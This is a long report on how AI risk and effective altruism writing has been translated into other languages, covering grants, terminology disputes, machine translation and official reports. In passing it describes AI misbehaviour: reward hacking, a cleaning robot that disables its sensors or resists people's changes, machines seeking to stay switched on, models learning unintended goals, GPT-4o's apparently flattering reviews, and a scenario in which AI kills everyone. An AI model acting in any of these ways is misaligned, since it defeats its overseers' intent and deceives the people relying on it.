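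Rose admitted that the comparison favors the translator. Somebody still has to get the text to readers, and readers without English have trouble finding a job or a conference in the field. But each text matters more to a reader who has little else available in the language.

Ranking texts in hindsight also favors those that worked on English speakers. Rose ranked texts partly by how many respondents to Open Philanthropy's survey said the texts had influenced them or introduced them to the ideas, and those respondents had already joined an overwhelmingly English-speaking community. An essay that moved students in Oxford or Berkeley might have no effect in Hanoi, and the survey couldn't identify essays that had failed in Berkeley but would work there.

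The call was open to most languages with more than five million speakers. It named 13:

- French, Portuguese, Spanish, Italian, German and Polish
- Russian, Turkish, Persian and Arabic
- Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese

Neither Chinese nor Hindi is included. When a reader asked about Indian languages, Rose replied that applications for Hindi would be welcome. Another reader suggested Mandarin because people in China could matter a great deal to the race to build AI.

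Rose accepted Todd's point about politics and promised to consider it for some languages, but saw no reason to keep waiting on French, Spanish or Japanese. The two disagreed about Japanese, which Todd had placed among the four languages that should wait longest. Rose also agreed that translations need to be good and work best alongside local organisers, but didn't think either point justified more delay.

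An intern, Guille Costa, had supervised several members of the movement and several outside professionals translating into Portuguese, and then judged the translations without knowing who had done each one. The best work from each group was about equally good. As Rose said, a comparison with one judge and a handful of translators is weak evidence that translators need not belong to the movement, but it supported the advice to hire professionals and check their work. It also slightly weakens Todd's premise, at least for a European language.

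At first Rose asked for five hours a week. In March 2023 the minimum increased to 20, and Rose added that applicants for Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese were especially welcome because few people had applied for those languages.

### The coordination sheet

Rose started a public spreadsheet to stop translators from duplicating one another's work. It has a row for each text and a column for each of the 13 languages in the call, plus Norwegian and Serbian. Translators fill in a cell with a link, a word such as "done", or the name of somebody to ask. A blank cell means nobody has reported a translation.

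The AI block has 11 rows, including Ngo's introduction, a course on alignment, the blogger Tim Urban's long explainer on superintelligence, essays on disputes between experts, and three Wikipedia articles. The block on the fundamentals of effective altruism has 14 rows, two of which are TED talks with subtitles in most of the languages. A fair comparison should probably leave out the Wikipedia articles and the talks, so the table gives the shares with and without them.

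| Rows counted | Texts | Filled cells | All cells | Share filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI block | 11 | 18 | 165 | 11% |
| AI block without Wikipedia | 8 | 15 | 120 | 13% |
| AI block plus three AI texts filed elsewhere | 14 | 29 | 210 | 14% |
| Effective altruism fundamentals | 14 | 84 | 210 | 40% |
| Fundamentals without the TED talks | 12 | 61 | 180 | 34% |

By any count, a basic text on effective altruism was at least twice as likely as an AI text to have an entry in a given language. None of the 18 AI entries links to an ordinary public web page, whereas many in the fundamentals block do. Five of the AI entries are translations still in progress, five are finished but unpublished, five link to documents on shared drives, and three are Wikipedia articles marked only "yes".

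Another row complicates this apparent preference for ethics over AI. 80,000 Hours' introductory article on AI risk, which is filed with the charity's other work, has entries in five of the 15 languages (33 per cent), about the average for the fundamentals. That is more than any of the charity's articles on other global problems has, including pandemics and climate change (four each) and nuclear war (three). *The Most Important Century*, a series arguing that AI could make this century decisive for humanity, also has entries in five languages.

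So translators were willing to take on AI, but they mostly left the more advanced writing untranslated. "Yudkowsky Contra Ngo On Agents", an essay by Alexander about an argument between two specialists, has one entry. Somebody who read the introduction in Italian and wanted to know what the experts disagreed about would soon have had to read in English.

Rose (2022) warned at the top of the sheet that, as of 8 September 2022, it was "very incomplete" and that a text or language missing from it might well have translations. Contributors kept adding to the sheet until at least May 2023, but the warning stayed. For example, the sheet links to LessWrong.ru for essays on rationality but never for AI texts, although the site has some.

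There are also errors in the other direction. Effective altruism's French organisation had the AI risk article "in progress", but 80,000 Hours lists three French articles from September 2023, none about AI. Either the French team dropped the article or nobody told 80,000 Hours about it. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of what people could read. The gap between the two blocks is more reliable, as long as translators forgot to report AI texts about as often as other texts.

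### A German word for longtermism

Konstantin Pilz spent about ten hours a week over three months of 2022 producing German texts on longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Open Philanthropy funded the work. Pilz reckoned that Germany had the largest effective altruism community outside the English-speaking world, but that only the press had written about longtermism in German.

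Pilz began with three introductions to longtermism. He then turned to 80,000 Hours' articles on AI, biological catastrophes, nuclear war and priorities research, followed by five basic texts on effective altruism and part of *The Most Important Century*. For climate change he used another charity's report instead of the 80,000 Hours article, which ranks the problem below several others. He thought the article was true but more likely to scare Germans off than to attract them, and readers of the German collection would not be able to tell that he had replaced it.

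Before publishing anything, Pilz wanted a German word for "longtermism", because he expected the first choice to stick. In June 2022 he offered €50 for the best suggestion, and Simon Grimm offered another €200 for an especially promising one. Replies to *Contest*, the forum post announcing the prize, ranged from the literal *Langzeitismus* to *Giga-Generationen-Vertrag*, a "contract between giga-generations". One contributor asked a German grandmother, who chose *Langfristigkeit*, roughly "long-termness".

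The most serious reply was that German already had a name for the field, *Zukunftsethik* (the ethics of the future), which philosophers had written about for decades. Hans Jonas argued for a duty to ensure that humanity continues to exist, and Dieter Birnbacher published a utilitarian version in 1988. Others objected that people would associate the word with these theories. Jonas's duty is close to Kant's ethics and requires only that future people exist, while longtermists also want those people's lives to go as well as possible. Birnbacher's version would encourage the mistaken belief that every longtermist is a utilitarian.

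Todd's worry about words looks justified here, even for a language he considered relatively close. Part of the idea had been available in German since before most of the English-speaking movement's members were born, yet the movement thought it was bringing German readers something new. A translator who didn't know Jonas would have presented that part as new too.

Pilz (2022) then tested seven candidate words on 32 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and reported the results in *Germans' opinions on translations of "longtermism"*. Respondents scored each word twice, as the name of a view and as a label for a person who holds it. *Zukunftsschutz*, "future protection", had the highest combined score at 9.0, ahead of "Longtermism" at 7.9.

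The wording of the questionnaire helped the winner, *Zukunftsschutz*. Each word was introduced as meaning that more priority is given to the *Schutz*, or protection, of future generations, so the definition already contained half of the winning word. A commenter noticed this, and Pilz conceded that he had favoured the word and might have had it in mind when writing the questions. *Zukunftsschutz* also sounds like *Klimaschutz*, climate protection, and quite a few respondents mistook the whole idea for environmentalism.

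Respondents also leaned towards keeping the English word, with an average of 3.97 on a scale from 1 to 6, where 3.5 is neutral. With 32 answers and a standard deviation of 1.49, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 0.54:

3.97 − 0.54 = 3.43

That is just below neutral, so the survey can't rule out that Germans had no preference at all.

Pilz kept the English term "Longtermism" because German newspapers and magazines had already written about it, mostly critically, and he wanted people who searched for the word to find a friendlier account too. He put the German term aside for future projects. Journalists can read English, and they had established the word in German before any translator got to it. This is a problem for the case for delay, because Todd assumed that nothing is settled in a language with no translations.

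### Where the German texts got stuck

Proofreading took the most time. Pilz used one translator from within the movement and several commercial services, whose quality varied a lot. He then went through every text himself, mostly to fix the style. The article on biological risks needed changes almost throughout because its translator had no background in the life sciences. A machine draft read much better after a translator had revised it, so he advised keeping a person involved. Checking was also the one job he couldn't send to an agency, since it needed somebody who knew both the ideas and the language.

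When Pilz described the project in September 2022, eight posts from *The Most Important Century* had been translated into German by paid translators, but no German speaker had found time to proofread them. At least six of the eight were about AI, including an explanation of why alignment could be hard and a summary of forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive. The shortage of proofreaders affected AI writing most because Pilz had started with longtermism in general and reached the AI series last.

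None of the texts was public at that point, not even the ones Pilz had finished checking. Publishing them well required a website and some skill at search engine optimization, and he was still looking for somebody to help. Some came out about half a year after Pilz's account. 80,000 Hours dates the German article on priorities research to February 2023 and the one on AI to March 2023, but lists no German version of the article on nuclear war.

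Pilz had earlier won a prize in a funder's competition for project ideas by proposing an international organisation that would translate such texts into many languages. After three months of practice he was less keen. Native speakers were needed to find good translators, check their work and publish it, and a head office could do little beyond getting authors' permission and raising money. He also came to think that introductions are better written from scratch in each language, which is close to Todd's 2018 recommendation.

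### From part-time translators to a full-time team

Open Philanthropy moved in the other direction. On 7 November 2023 it closed the programme for part-time translators, after around 40 grants worth around $950,000. The average grant was therefore about $24,000:

950,000 ÷ 40 = 23,750

The funder's reason was that forty small projects, most of them in a single language, needed a lot of attention from its small staff. It now wanted people who would work on translation full time for at least half a year, set up an organisation, and hire and check contractors. It no longer wanted applicants who preferred to do the translating themselves. Todd had asked for well-funded teams instead of scattered efforts, and Open Philanthropy reached a similar view for administrative reasons.

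At 10 cents a word, translating a 75,000-word book costs $7,500, and a small publisher might pay another $3,000 or so for the licence. The $950,000 would have covered about 90 such books if publishers had been willing to issue them, which is far from certain. The grants also paid for checking and publishing texts that no company would have taken on. But a printed book has an editor, a distributor and a place in a national library, and much of what the grants produced had none of these.

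Funding continued after the programme closed. Open Philanthropy's page on translation grants listed a total of $1,545,047 in March 2024, nearly $600,000 more than the November figure. Either the funder made large grants that winter or the page includes money for organisations that the earlier figure left out. By April 2025 the total in Open Philanthropy's *Funding for effective altruism related translation projects* was about $1,766,000, so growth had slowed to about $220,000 in 13 months.

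The recipients worked in 15 languages, including every language in the 2022 call except Polish, plus Norwegian, Serbian and Hindi. No edition of an AI risk book is on record in Hindi or Arabic, so grant-funded translations may have reached readers of those languages before book publishers did. Chinese is absent, which fits the funder's promise to be careful about politics. The page doesn't divide the money by subject, so outsiders can't tell how much went to AI and how much to charity and ethics.

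The largest known translation grant went to Tlön, the team behind the Spanish site mentioned above. Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists $653,072 for Tlön to translate and distribute writing on AI safety, global catastrophic risks and effective altruism. That is more than 27 times the average part-time grant. The translation page doesn't name Tlön among its recipients, so this grant may be separate from the funding described there. If so, the total is about $2.4 million.

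Tlön closely resembles the central organisation that Pilz had given up on. When it launched the Spanish site in March 2025, it planned to add two to four articles a month and to translate important new posts within a week of their publication in English. It also turned every article into audio, mostly with synthetic voices, and was adapting the same software for Arabic, French, Italian, Korean and Japanese. A copy of Tlön's website lists the core collection in Italian, Japanese, Korean, Spanish and Turkish, so Tlön had added three of the five planned languages by then, but not Arabic or French.

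Pilz's texts stayed in a folder because there was nowhere to publish them. A shared website solves that problem, but it doesn't supply proofreaders who know the field. Even the Spanish collection still had gaps in AI safety in early 2026.

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Older forum posts with instructions for translators to apply to "Open Phil" refer to the same organisation.

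Some people still choose what to translate without waiting for a grant-maker to set priorities. Around the time *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, Tapatakt was translating its online supplement into Russian. The book itself has not yet appeared in Russian. The supplement's English sentences were long, and Tapatakt had to split one into three. Tapatakt hoped that the book was better edited, and suspected that much of the writing on AI safety also has overlong sentences.

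## Research papers, official reports and machine translation

Volunteers and a grant programme have supported the translation of forum posts, but hardly anyone translates technical papers, which have no foreign publisher to pay for the work. At about 500 words a page, a 29-page paper has 14,500 words, and a professional translation would cost $1,450 at 10 cents a word. The English original is free, so nobody could recover the cost by selling the translation. Researchers could do the work unpaid, but their careers depend on publishing new results in English.

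Papers also change after they first appear. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, appeared in three versions between 5 June 2019 and 1 December 2021. A translation of the first version would need to be checked against the two later ones.

Age explains less than cost does about which works were translated. Two years after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared, Sodhani (2018) still recommended it as an excellent introduction in *A Summary of Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. *Superintelligence* was nearly four years old when it came out in Bulgarian.

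### Five papers in five languages

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sets out five research problems about accidents with AI systems. It illustrates each one with a robot that cleans an office. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route, or disable its own vision so that it finds no mess. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a more abstract case, in which a trained model itself searches for ways to reach a goal. They call this "mesa-optimization" and ask how the model's goal might differ from the one it was trained on.

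The table adds three papers from earlier sections and covers Chinese, Japanese, Spanish, French and Russian.

| Paper | Full translation found | Partial substitutes found |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks | Russian | – |
| "Racing to the Precipice" | None | – |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | None | Chinese abstract, Russian summary, video with a Japanese title |
| *Risks from Learned Optimization* | None | – |
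| "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" | Russian | – |

Five papers in five languages make 25 possible translations, and two exist:

2 ÷ 25 = 8%

The six books tabulated earlier have seven confirmed editions out of a possible 30 in the same five languages, or 23 per cent. The figure for papers is a minimum because it comes from authors' own lists, LessWrong.ru and a few searches in Chinese and Russian, which could easily have missed a Spanish or French version on a university's website.

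Both translations are into Russian, the only one of the five languages with no confirmed edition of any of the six books. Volunteers, rather than publishers, probably produced the translations. They chose papers that a patient layperson can follow and did not translate the ones on game theory and mesa-optimizers.

### What readers get instead

Chinese programmers can download *Concrete Problems*, by Amodei and colleagues, from the file-sharing site CSDN. The upload contains the full paper in English with a Chinese translation of the abstract on top, leaving the other 28 pages untranslated. The Chinese abstract mentions five problems but names only four, omitting "scalable supervision".

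Russian speakers have a summary. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, offers Sodhani's article in Russian. It is much easier than the paper, and it loses something on the way. To stop a robot from breaking things, Amodei and colleagues first consider a penalty for any change to the room:

penalty = d(sᵢ, s₀)

Here s₀ is the state of the room at the start, sᵢ is its state now, and d measures the distance between them. They warn that a robot trained this way would resist every other source of change, including people's actions. A better penalty would compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But "nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box isn't really passive.

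In the summary, Sodhani warns only that the penalty could make the robot useless, because nearly everything it does affects the room. Someone who reads only the summary won't learn that the robot might also fight you when you move your own furniture, which is much closer to what worries people about advanced AI.

VoiceTube, a site for learning English, offers Japanese speakers a talk about the paper from the YouTube channel Computerphile. The title is in Japanese, the captions are in English, and users can tap a word to look it up. The captions mistakenly give "OpenAI" as "opening iEARN", an error that a translation program would repeat. The speaker recommends the paper and says that anyone can read it, but reading it requires English.

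Wikipedia's coverage of AI alignment does not always match the availability of translated books. The enthusiast who had Claude translate *Keep the Future Human* in 2025 looked for Wikipedia articles on AI alignment in the 17 target languages and found none in eight: Dutch, Italian, Turkish, Danish, Greek, Hebrew, Latvian and Malay. Yet publishers have issued three of the six books in Italian and two in Turkish. Arabic had an article, although nobody has confirmed an Arabic edition of any of the books.

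Course readings add little local material, since the Italian and Japanese groups took theirs from an English syllabus, but universities add more. In July 2026 Fudan University issued a Chinese report on trends in AI governance for a forum at the World AI Conference. The report starts from China's own *Global AI Governance Action Plan* and covers what had happened since. Chinese readers don't need a translation of it, but the literature they get refers to different key documents than the English literature does.

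### Official reports

Governments and international bodies translate their reports because they want other governments to read them. The most important example is the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how to reduce them. Thirty nations agreed to the project at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it.

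The full *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) went up in English on 29 January 2025, according to the UK government's page for it. Executive summaries in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish followed 20 days later, on 18 February, but the full report stayed in English. The summaries were a little late, because the Paris summit where Bengio's team presented the report had ended a week earlier. Spanish readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* waited 169 days for a translation, though their publisher had to translate a whole book.

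An interim report, published on 17 May 2024, has summaries in the same five languages. The update log on the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* page shows no later addition of translations, so they may have been there from the first day.

The five languages are the official languages of the United Nations other than English. This selection is almost the reverse of the book trade's. Korean, Czech and Italian lead the table of books but got no summary, while Arabic, Chinese and Russian each got one. Yudkowsky and Soares most need readers in Chinese and Russian, but their book has yet to appear in either language. Germany and Brazil each had a representative on the report's advisory panel, but there was no summary in German or Portuguese.

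The UN's advisory body on AI finished *Governing AI for Humanity* in September 2024, and the UN has published the full report, not just a summary, in Chinese and Spanish. In both translations, the members say their agreement is broad but not "unilateral", where they surely meant "unanimous". Two translators are unlikely to have made that mistake independently, so it probably came from the English.

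The UN's newer scientific panel, which the General Assembly created in 2025, also had a Spanish edition of its preliminary report available in July 2026 (Panel Científico Internacional Independiente sobre Inteligencia Artificial, 2026). A Mexican health-sector website reposted it. The panel plans to update the report during the year with summaries on particular topics, and the Spanish edition will fall behind unless these are translated too.

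Campaigners can do the same on a smaller scale. The Millennium Project's *Gobernanza de la Transición hacia la Inteligencia Artificial General (IAG)* (2025) is the Spanish version of a report for a council of former UN General Assembly presidents. It warns that AI matching or exceeding human intelligence could arrive this decade. The organisation wants a UN process, so it has an obvious reason to pay for a Spanish translation.

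We have not checked whether the 2026 edition of the safety report has official translations. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) appears on the French-language side of Bengio's website with an abstract in English. Bengio works in Montreal, so the reason can't be a lack of someone who writes French. In German, the technology news site heise online reported in *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that safety practices weren't keeping up with the technology.

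### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 while the United States and China race each other. In one ending, AI kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the other, a small American committee gets its AI under control just in time and strikes a deal with a weaker Chinese superintelligence.

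The scenario came out on 3 April 2025, and Chinese articles about it appeared within a day. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, an analysis of nine such items, turned up only one full translation. Somebody had made it with Google's Gemini 2.5, and it had 105 views. A thread about the scenario on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, had 155,480:

155,480 ÷ 105 ≈ 1,480

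The ratio overstates the thread's popularity, because glancing at a discussion takes less effort than opening a 71-page report. The analysis also gives exactly 105 views for a video about the scenario, so one of the two counts may be a copying error. But even if the translation had ten times as many readers, its audience would still be very small. The people arguing on Zhihu seem to have read the English original, which was available in China without special software.

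Everyone else got a summary. Several writers gave the report's length as 76 pages, which suggests that they were copying one another. An article on two mainstream sites, Sina Finance and The Paper, included a timeline with every reference to China removed. On the video site Bilibili, somebody posted the first 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander, with Chinese subtitles, which left out the parts on the race with China and on misalignment. One of the most faithful retellings was a short post that its author labelled science fiction, and it had 24 views two weeks later. In Taiwan, *Business Weekly* ran a summary on 24 April.

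A library page at the Freie Universität Berlin describes *AI 2027* in German, but it links to the English text and mentions no German translation. It calls the scenario realistic and the happier ending "more cooperative". Whether Japanese, Spanish, French or Russian versions exist has not been checked.

| Document | English release | Translation found | Extent | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim safety report | 17 May 2024 | Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian, Spanish | Summary | Possibly none |
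| *Governing AI for Humanity* | September 2024 | Chinese, Spanish | Report | Chinese title page has the same month |
| International AI Safety Report 2025 | 29 January 2025 | Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian, Spanish | Summary | 20 days |
| *AI 2027* | 3 April 2025 | Chinese | Whole, by machine | Weeks at most |

### How good is machine translation?

The *Keep the Future Human* translation experiment cost about $2.65 per language, including the computing used to write the software. If a model can translate *AI 2027* in an afternoon, it is reasonable to ask whether translations still need rights, grants and proofreaders.

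Claude Sonnet 4 read the whole essay and wrote a short summary and a glossary of important terms. It then used both to translate one chapter at a time, and a program joined the chapters. The glossary was meant to keep terms consistent across chapters, but in Danish the model still switched between the English word "alignment" and a Danish one.

Some chapters came out with the end missing. Models read and write text in pieces called tokens, and the experimenter had capped each chapter at about 16,000 of them. The same passage takes far more tokens in some languages than in others. The first chapter needed 1,051 in English, 1,464 in Spanish, 2,541 in Arabic and 3,309 in Greek:

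3,309 ÷ 1,051 ≈ 3.1

Raising the cap fixes this, but somebody has to notice the problem first. The experimenter was fluent in Dutch and could read some Spanish, so for most of the languages the only checks came from friends and another model, GPT-4o. GPT-4o's reviews always suggested improvements and then described the translation as mostly fine, which the experimenter suspected was flattery.

The German longtermism project's comparison of a raw machine draft with a revised one is even older. It used one judge, one language and software from before ChatGPT, so it is very weak evidence about models in late 2026, but it suggests that a translator's revision saves the proofreader time.

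Better evidence would come from having several models translate the same safety essay into, say, Korean, Arabic and Polish, and having specialists grade the terms and the argument separately without knowing who or what had translated each version. No such test from 2025 or 2026 has turned up, so the case for good quality depends on the models' general progress since 2025.

MIRI refused to publish unchecked machine translations of its online supplement. It wanted several skilled people to read both the English and the translation, which most volunteers who offered to run the text through a model couldn't provide. It did not object to professional translators using a model to work faster. Quality was only part of the reason for the refusal. Better models make fewer mistakes, but an organisation with no Vietnamese speakers still can't check whether it agrees with the Vietnamese version of its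 website.

A reader in Hanoi might still prefer a flawed translation of the supplement to none. The reader and MIRI will naturally disagree about how good a translation must be, because MIRI would take the blame for a bad sentence, while the reader has to do without a missing page. One compromise is to publish the machine translation with a clear warning and a link to the English. That would suit the answers to common questions better than a draft treaty, where one wrong verb can change an obligation.

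### What a cheap translation lacks

Fluent prose can hide errors in translating new terms. "Alignment" has no settled equivalent in several languages, and the model in the 2025 experiment often translated it as the word for putting things in a straight line.

| Language | The model's choice | Usual sense | Other words in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | *wyrównanie* | Levelling; settling accounts | *dostosowywanie* (adapting), *zgodność* (conformity), *wychowywanie* (upbringing) |
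| Russian | *выравнивание* | Levelling | *согласование* (coordination) |
| Malay | *penjajaran* | Possibly physical alignment | *penyelarasan*, in Indonesian |
| Dutch, German | *alignment* | English word kept | – |

People haven't settled on a Polish word for "alignment" either. Polish effective altruists chose *dostosowywanie* after a long debate, Wikipedia uses *zgodność*, and a government document uses the word for bringing up a child. A Pole who came across all these terms might not realise that they refer to one problem.

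A mistranslated term can change or even reverse the meaning of a passage. *Keep the Future Human* calls for closing the gates to AGI, meaning that nobody should build it. In one place, the Polish translation has people closing the gates "for AGI". On CSDN, the Chinese abstract of *Concrete Problems* translates "reward hacking" with 黑客攻击, the ordinary expression for a hacker's attack. Amodei and colleagues use the term for a system that finds a loophole in its own instructions, without any intruder.

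Official translators have similar difficulties. The first page of the UK government's *Rapport international sur la sûreté de l'IA* (2025) uses *sûreté* for "safety" in the title and *sécurité* in the line above it. French engineers use both words, but the meanings swap between industries. *Sûreté* means protection against accidents at a nuclear plant and protection against attackers at an airport.

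Spanish has a single everyday word, *seguridad*, for both safety and security, and the UK government's *Informe internacional sobre la seguridad de la IA* (2025) uses it. The University of Costa Rica published a digest of the findings, *Principales hallazgos del Informe internacional sobre la seguridad de la IA* (Bengio, 2025), under the heading of cybersecurity. The word's double meaning may explain that choice, or the editors may simply have wanted Bengio in their collection. But a Spanish reader could easily take *seguridad de la IA* to be about keeping hackers out.

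Editors don't always catch errors in machine translation. heise online used machine translation to help produce the English version of its article on the 2026 report, and editors then reviewed it. The English version explains general-purpose AI, which includes ordinary chatbots, as "general artificial intelligence", a phrase that usually means a machine as capable as a person at nearly everything. The confusion may have started in the German article, but the editors didn't correct it. An agreed glossary would prevent most such errors, and it needn't be long. The organiser of the German project thought good translations of about 25 terms would be enough.

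Readers also have to know that a text exists, and the machine-translated Chinese version of *AI 2027* had hardly any readers. People discovered the scenario because somebody wrote about it in Chinese on a site they already visited. The library page in Berlin similarly lets German students know about the English text, which they can then translate with a model. Local summaries and machine translation therefore work best together, but good summaries by people with an audience are scarcer.

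Finally, officials, journalists and scholars need wording they can quote and that someone takes responsibility for. The Chinese edition of *Governing AI for Humanity* has its own ISBN and an address for permissions, so a ministry in Beijing and a university in Shanghai can cite the same sentence. If two civil servants each translate *AI 2027* with a model, they will get different sentences, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors will have approved neither version.

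## What the selection did to understanding abroad

Publishers abroad issued a handful of books, volunteers translated some essays, and hardly anyone translated the papers. It is tempting to conclude that foreign readers met an older, more philosophical and more alarming version of the field than English speakers did. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The readers who matter depend on translation.
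2. The translated works differ in content from the untranslated ones.
3. Nothing else filled the gap.
4. The mistakes people abroad actually make match what was missing.

All four conditions have to hold for the same readers. A pensioner in Dresden may depend on translation but never write about AI, while the head of a laboratory in Beijing may have strange ideas about alignment but excellent English.

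### Who depends on a translation

Specialists mostly don't depend on translations. Ivan Snetkov, who teaches at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, published a long article on alignment in a Russian philosophy journal, *Метаэтические основания выравнивания искусственного интеллекта* ("Metaethical foundations of AI alignment", 2025). He cites page numbers from the 2019 English edition of Russell's *Human Compatible* and refers several times to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. For the American philosopher John Rawls, he cites a Russian translation from 1995. He seems to use a translation when there is one and to read English when there isn't.

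Many younger Chinese scientists also follow the English debate on X and other international platforms, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three of the country's leading researchers. Two of the three, all older men, have worked in the United States. Zhou Bowen, who runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, spent more than a decade at IBM, and Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University spent two years at the University of Illinois.

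In Spain, the philosopher Antonio Diéguez wrote about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in the magazine Letras Libres in January 2026, two months before the Spanish edition came out. He translated the title himself as *Si alguien la construye, morimos todos*, which differs from the publisher's version. In Mexico, a contributor to a research site at the national university summarised a *New York Times* profile of Yudkowsky in Spanish. LET's summary, *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, went up on 7 October 2025, 25 days after the original article and almost five months before the Spanish book.

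This evidence is biased, because someone who gave up on the English texts probably never wrote an article about them. The people who did write are therefore the least likely to need a translation, but they are also the people who explain the subject to everybody else.

The first premise fails for researchers and most journalists, but it is much more plausible for the general public and holds for many of the people the 2025 book was written for. A Spaniard who urged MIRI to have its book translated argued that AI risk was already a topic among European elites and officials but wasn't reaching ordinary citizens, whose concerns politicians respond to. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty, which needs support from voters as well as experts.

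### What a reader of the books alone would have learned

We can test the second premise by imagining a Korean who read every AI risk book as it appeared in Korean and nothing else on the subject. This person would have read *Superintelligence* in 2017, *Human Compatible* in 2021 and *If Anyone Builds It* in the spring of 2026. *The Coming Wave* also came out in Korean, in late 2023 at the earliest, but the exact date is uncertain.

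The table covers eight ideas. "Yes" means that one of these books explains the idea, even if under another name. "In part" means that the books contain only an early version of the idea or a passing example.

| Idea | Meaning | By 2018 | By 2022 | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of goals from intelligence | A very capable machine could want almost anything | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Convergent subgoals | Nearly any goal gives a machine reason to stay switched on and gain resources | Yes | Yes | Yes |
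| Reward hacking | A system finds a loophole in its instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Goals that training did not intend | A system trained for one thing ends up pursuing another | No | No | Yes |
| Learning from human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and it learns to give the kind they prefer | In part | In part | Yes |
| Interpretability | Working out what happens inside a trained network | In part | In part | Yes |
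| Testing for dangerous abilities | Checking whether a model can, say, help to make a weapon | In part | In part | In part |
| International limits | States agree to restrict the most capable AI | In part | In part | Yes |
| **Explained in full** | | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

Some of these marks are judgement calls. Bostrom covers reward hacking under the name "perverse instantiation" and illustrates it with imaginary machines that make people smile by paralysing their faces. A Korean who had read him would know the idea but might not recognise it in a news story about a program cheating at a game. He also proposes testing with "tripwires", checks that shut a system down if they detect dangerous activity. Suleyman describes audits, and Yudkowsky and Soares recount one test of a model's hacking skills, but mainly to show how persistent the model was. None of them gives much sense of how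 large a part of the field such testing has become.

The middle column is the surprising one. *Human Compatible* adds a lot to the Korean reader's understanding, particularly Russell's proposal that machines should learn what people want by watching what they choose, but it doesn't complete any of the missing rows. In June 2019, Hubinger and colleagues published their paper on unintended goals that models can learn in training, so this reader waited nearly seven years for a Korean book that explained the problem.

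*The Alignment Problem* by Brian Christian describes both human feedback and interpretability, but its foreign editions have not been checked. If a Korean edition came out by 2022, the score for that year in that column would rise from three to five.

An American who read only trade books would have had nearly the same gaps. That reader could have read Christian in 2020, but would have waited until September 2025 for a popular book built around unintended goals. English-speaking reviewers also tend to describe the field through its books. Lawfare, an American site on law and security, places *If Anyone Builds It* in a line of books from Bostrom through Tegmark and Russell to Darren McKee's *Uncontrollable* (2023). Much of the difference in content is therefore between people who read books and people who read forums and papers, whatever their language. Readers who depend on translation also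 get the books later and can't follow footnotes to untranslated sources.

"Older" and "more philosophical" are fair descriptions of what Korean readers had until 2026, but "more alarming" is harder to defend. Russell's book is fairly hopeful, and Suhrkamp seems to have toned Bostrom down. His English subtitle is *Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, while the German subtitle of *Superintelligenz* means "scenarios of a coming revolution". The blurb does warn that our future might depend on a superintelligence as the gorillas' now depends on us, but it then promises a fascinating journey. Some of the forum writing is also as bleak as any of the books, since Yudkowsky wrote a good deal of it.

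The translated books leave out disagreement. Buck Shlegeris, who works on controlling AI systems that might be misaligned, thought the first two parts of *If Anyone Builds It* were the best explanation of the basic risk for a general audience. But he also thought the book ignored critical counterarguments, and he would tell people to skip the third part, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Shlegeris expects the world to change in important ways before anyone builds superintelligence, and these changes might affect whether everyone dies. Lawfare's reviewer lists questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open, including how hard alignment is and whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity. People have debated these points in hundreds of English posts, but a Dutch reader has only the book and perhaps a newspaper review.

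### What else there was to read

From early 2025, official documents filled some of the gaps in the table. In French, for example, the only confirmed AI risk books are Bostrom's and Tegmark's. The UK government's French summary of the International AI Safety Report adds that methods for explaining a model's output remain very limited, which is the main thing a lay reader needs to know about interpretability. It also says that a large AI company had raised its rating of its best model's biological risk from "low" to "medium", which shows readers that companies test for dangerous abilities and that the results can change.

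Bengio's team also reports a disagreement among experts that the popular books mostly leave out. Some experts think that risks such as losing control of AI are decades away, while others expect society-wide harm within a few years. A French official who read only this summary would get a newer and less alarming picture than one who read only Bostrom.

People who work on regulation have more detailed material. The evaluator METR wrote a sample safety policy for an imaginary AI company and had a language model translate it into French. The French version, *Cadre de Sécurité et de Sûreté*, opens with a warning that it may contain translation errors. There is also a version in Simplified Chinese. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a chapter on managing the risks of the most advanced models. Enssib, a French library school, describes it on a catalogue page titled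 *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

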